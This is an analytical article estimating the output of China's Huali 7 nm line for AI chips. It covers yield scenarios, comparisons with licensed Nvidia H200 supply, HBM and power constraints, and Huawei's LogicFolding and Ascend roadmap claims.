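SMIC's accounts don't help much in updating the February estimate, because its results could be this strong whether 7 nm output had doubled or barely changed. The company had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8 per cent of it from China, and shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). But the AI-related products that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, singled out were power, specialty memory and controller chips, which foundries usually make on older processes.

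Some designers have obtained capacity. MetaX said its C600, which it described as entirely Chinese-made, had entered mass production in May, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. MetaX didn't disclose the volume in the article.

After the November US rule made foreign foundries harder to use, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame said they were working with Chinese suppliers, and Enflame said it had a healthy order backlog. But shares in Biren, Iluvatar and MetaX fell on 25 November to their lowest since listing, then recovered slightly the next day. An industry analyst told Yicai Global that even companies with enough orders might have to reconsider when they could get manufacturing capacity and how much. That fits the critics' view that Chinese chip companies are limited by wafer supply rather than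 demand.

### An estimate of Huali's output

Nobody has published the number of AI chips that Huali expects to make. A rough estimate is possible if the line makes chips like Huawei's Ascend 910B, which covers about 666 square millimetres. The usual approximation for the number of rectangular chips that fit on a round wafer is:

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the chip's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, which gives 106. The second subtracts 26 for incomplete chips around the edge. That leaves 80, the same number CSIS gave for the 910B.

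The rest of the estimate follows in four steps:

1. At 3,000 wafers a month, the line would print 240,000 chips a month, good and bad.
2. Multiplying by the yield gives the number that work.
3. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two such chips, so dividing by two gives the number of processors.
4. The H200's TPP is about 32 per cent higher than the 910C's, so dividing by 1.32 gives H200 equivalents.

| Assumed yield | Good chips a month | Two-chip processors a month | H200 equivalents a month | H200 equivalents a year |
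|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24,000 | 12,000 | 9,100 | 109,000 |
| 20% | 48,000 | 24,000 | 18,200 | 218,000 |
| 50% | 120,000 | 60,000 | 45,500 | 545,000 |

The yields are assumptions. The middle one is the figure CSIS's source gave for the 910B in March 2025. SMIC has probably improved since, though analysts still considered its 7 nm yields weak, according to the March 2026 Reuters story in Dawn. The low case is included because a new line usually starts with lower yields than an established one. The high case would be an impressive result for Huali's first year.

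If defects fall at random, a simple model gives the yield as e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. For a chip this size, the middle case's 20 per cent yield means about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. With 43 per cent more defects, the yield would halve to 10 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, Huali would need 57 per cent fewer defects. Moderate differences in cleanliness or alignment could therefore affect output more than another thousand wafers a month.

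The table may understate output, because Huawei may be able to sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off. It overstates output by assuming that no processors fail during packaging and that the whole line makes AI chips. It also takes "a few thousand" wafers to mean 3,000. Using 2,000 would reduce every result by a third, and using 5,000 would increase it by two-thirds.

Almost none of this output could arrive in 2026. A 7 nm wafer takes months to process, so wafers started in December would come out in spring 2027 at the earliest, and Huawei would still have to package the chips. The annual figures could apply to 2027 only if Huali ran the line at full capacity all year.

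Making the 300,000 to 600,000 Ascend 910Cs forecast for 2026 would take only about 3,100 to 6,300 wafers a month at 16 good chips a wafer, far less than the 20,000 that China was supposedly approaching. SMIC may have had much less capacity than that, phone chips and other designers' chips may have used most of the capacity, or Huawei may have lacked other parts. If Huawei lacked other parts, more wafers alone would not give it more finished processors.

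Phone chips alone could take up most of the capacity of Huali's first stage. About 450 chips the size of the Kirin 9030 fit on a wafer, and about 320 would work at a 71 per cent yield, which corresponds to a 20 per cent yield for the larger chip. Ten million phones would need about 31,000 of the 36,000 wafers that Huali could process in a year. Huawei could also move phone chips from SMIC to Huali and use the freed capacity at SMIC for AI chips, in which case China's supply of AI chips would still grow.

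### How that compares with the H200

The next table shows how many months Huali would need to match the main H200 quantities in computing power at each assumed yield.

| Quantity | Number of chips | Months at 10% yield | Months at 20% | Months at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US approvals by 11 May, including some AMD chips | 879,868 | 97 | 48 | 19 |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong in early November | 600,000 | 66 | 33 | 13 |
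| Nvidia's licensed sales, August to October | about 89,000 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | about 20,000 | 2 | 1 | less than 1 |

Huali's output would be small compared with the number of H200s that Washington had licensed, but Nvidia had sold fewer than that. At a 20 per cent yield, Huali's line would add about 55,000 H200 equivalents a quarter, roughly 60 per cent of Nvidia's licensed sales in its August to October quarter. After Nvidia stopped shipping, even the line's output in the low case would exceed the supply of new licensed H200s.

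If Beijing let in the chips in Hong Kong, Chinese companies would gain more computing power within weeks than a year of output from Huali's line could provide, even at a 50 per cent yield. Each Huali wafer would be more valuable if Beijing kept those chips out.

### What computing power leaves out

TPP is a theoretical maximum, and in use a processor often has to wait for data. For example, to produce each new word for a single user, a chip running a simple language model with 100 gigabytes of weights has to read all of them from memory. The H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 48 words a second. A chip with the same TPP and half the memory bandwidth could produce at most 24. A chip serving many users together can use each reading for all of them, but memory speed still matters a great deal for inference.

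Links between chips have a similar effect in training, when thousands of processors share the work and must exchange results. If H200s spent 20 per cent of their time waiting for one another and Huawei's processors spent 40 per cent, Huali's output in the middle case would fall from 18,200 H200 equivalents a month to about 13,600. These waiting times are illustrative. Huawei's two-chip design also adds a link inside the processor.

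Software can reduce the useful output further. Nori Chiou estimates that the H200 performs two to three times as well as the best Chinese accelerators. If that reflects actual use, 24,000 Chinese processors would equal 8,000 to 12,000 H200s instead of 18,200.

TPP also doesn't account for electricity use. Even if a 910C drew no more power than an H200, a data centre would need 13,200 of them to match the TPP of 10,000 H200s, and they would draw about 9.2 megawatts instead of 7. Lee and SemiAnalysis both found that the Kirin 9030, a phone chip, had a large efficiency disadvantage. The power gap would be wider if Huawei's AI chips were as inefficient, but phone cores and AI accelerators are too different to estimate one reliably from the other. Chinese companies can at least work on the power problem without a foreign supplier's permission.

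All of these adjustments probably favour the H200, so the estimates for Huali are closer to an upper limit on its useful output at each yield than to a forecast.

### High-bandwidth memory as a separate limit

After a foundry makes the chips for an AI processor, Huawei or its packaging supplier still has to mount several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The number of finished processors is therefore limited by whichever runs out first, good chips or HBM.

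Suppose that China had enough HBM for 600,000 processors in 2027, twice what SemiAnalysis expected for 2026, and that SMIC made the chips for 500,000 of them. In the middle case, Huali would make the chips for another 288,000 processors, but Huawei would have enough HBM to finish only 100,000 of those. The rest would have to wait for HBM or use slower memory. If SMIC's chips used up the whole HBM supply, Huali's line would add no AI processors with HBM, however good its yield.

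These quantities are hypothetical, and recent figures for Chinese HBM production are lacking. The best evidence about China's memory industry concerns ordinary DRAM, the memory chips that are stacked to make HBM. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's leading producer, had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier. CXMT attributed the growth from the second quarter to greater capacity, faster expansion of its plants and higher prices during a shortage that began in 2025.

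This gives CXMT plenty of money to invest, but it also makes HBM less attractive in the short run, because each wafer used for HBM is one that CXMT can't sell as ordinary DRAM while prices are high. Stacking also causes losses. If each of eight layers had a 98 per cent chance of bonding properly, only about 85 per cent of the stacks would work. The new products CXMT announced in September were a type of low-power memory common in phones, not HBM.

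Huawei is reportedly working with the memory maker SwaySure on plans for a state-backed DRAM plant in Shenzhen, to ease shortages and depend less on foreign suppliers (Li, 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*). The plant was still being planned in July 2026, so it could hardly supply many HBM stacks for Huali's first year of production.

The H200 avoids this bottleneck because it comes with its memory attached. The US has restricted China's purchases of separate HBM stacks since December 2024, but every H200 it licenses contains several. Importing H200s therefore eases China's shortages of both advanced logic chips and HBM, while producing wafers at Huali eases only the logic shortage and increases demand for HBM.

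### LogicFolding, faster Ascends and larger clusters

Huawei says it can get more out of the processes it has. On 25 May 2026 the head of its chip business, He Tingbo, presented a design method called LogicFolding and said Huawei would use it to start making 1.4 nm chips by 2031, without EUV machines. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips in 2028, so Huawei was promising to shorten its gap with TSMC to about three years. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), a Bloomberg story, put the existing gap at about five years.

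LogicFolding stacks parts of a circuit that would normally lie side by side, which fits more transistors into the same footprint and shortens the wires between them. A wire's resistance and its capacitance (the charge needed to change its voltage by a given amount) both grow with its length, so halving the length of a plain wire cuts its delay to about a quarter. Designers already insert small amplifiers into long wires to limit the delay, so the real benefit is smaller. Huawei calls the broader idea of cutting delays, instead of only shrinking transistors, the Tau Scaling Law. He Tingbo said the company had designed and made 381 chips on this principle in six years.

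Kitty Fok of the research firm IDC said the law sums up existing industry trends and is probably the first attempt by a company to turn them into a coherent theory. Huawei's 1.4 nm goal is harder to assess because node names no longer measure anything on a chip. Huawei could call a stacked chip 1.4 nm based on its total density, even if each layer were much coarser than TSMC's. Bloomberg said it was unclear whether Huawei could reach the leading edge this way.

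Even so, SMIC's shares rose more than 18 per cent that day, and Hua Hong Semiconductor's rose by the daily limit of 20 per cent.

He Tingbo promised that the Kirin phone chips due in the autumn would be the first to use LogicFolding. By September Huawei had a new phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, but Global Times gave no measurements of its speed, power use or structure. SemiAnalysis's detailed measurements from June are of the older Kirin 9030, so they show the process Huawei was starting from but not what LogicFolding adds.

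Even if the method works as Huawei says, it would improve the quality of China's chips more than it would ease the country's wafer shortage. Folding doesn't shrink the transistors, so each wafer still holds about the same number, and a processor with twice as many transistors needs about twice the silicon. Huawei would get more computing from each wafer only if the shorter wires let the chips run faster or waste less energy. Stacked layers are also harder to cool, which matters more in an AI processor running at full power than in a phone.

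Huawei also announced a faster schedule for its AI chips in September, according to Ma's article that month. It expected the Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and promised a new generation every year until 2029. "Ready" can mean that the design is finished, that the first samples work or that customers can buy the chip in quantity, and these stages may be many months apart. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, warned in the same article that an innovative design would not be enough if manufacturing capacity could not keep up.

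Huawei can also compensate for weaker processors by connecting more of them, and it announced improvements to those connections along with the new schedule. These clusters can make Chinese chips useful for training large models, but they need a lot of chips. To match the theoretical computing power of 100,000 H200s, Huawei would need 132,000 910C processors, each containing two chips, or 264,000 working chips in total. At a 20 per cent yield, that would take 16,500 wafers, or five and a half months of Huali's planned output.
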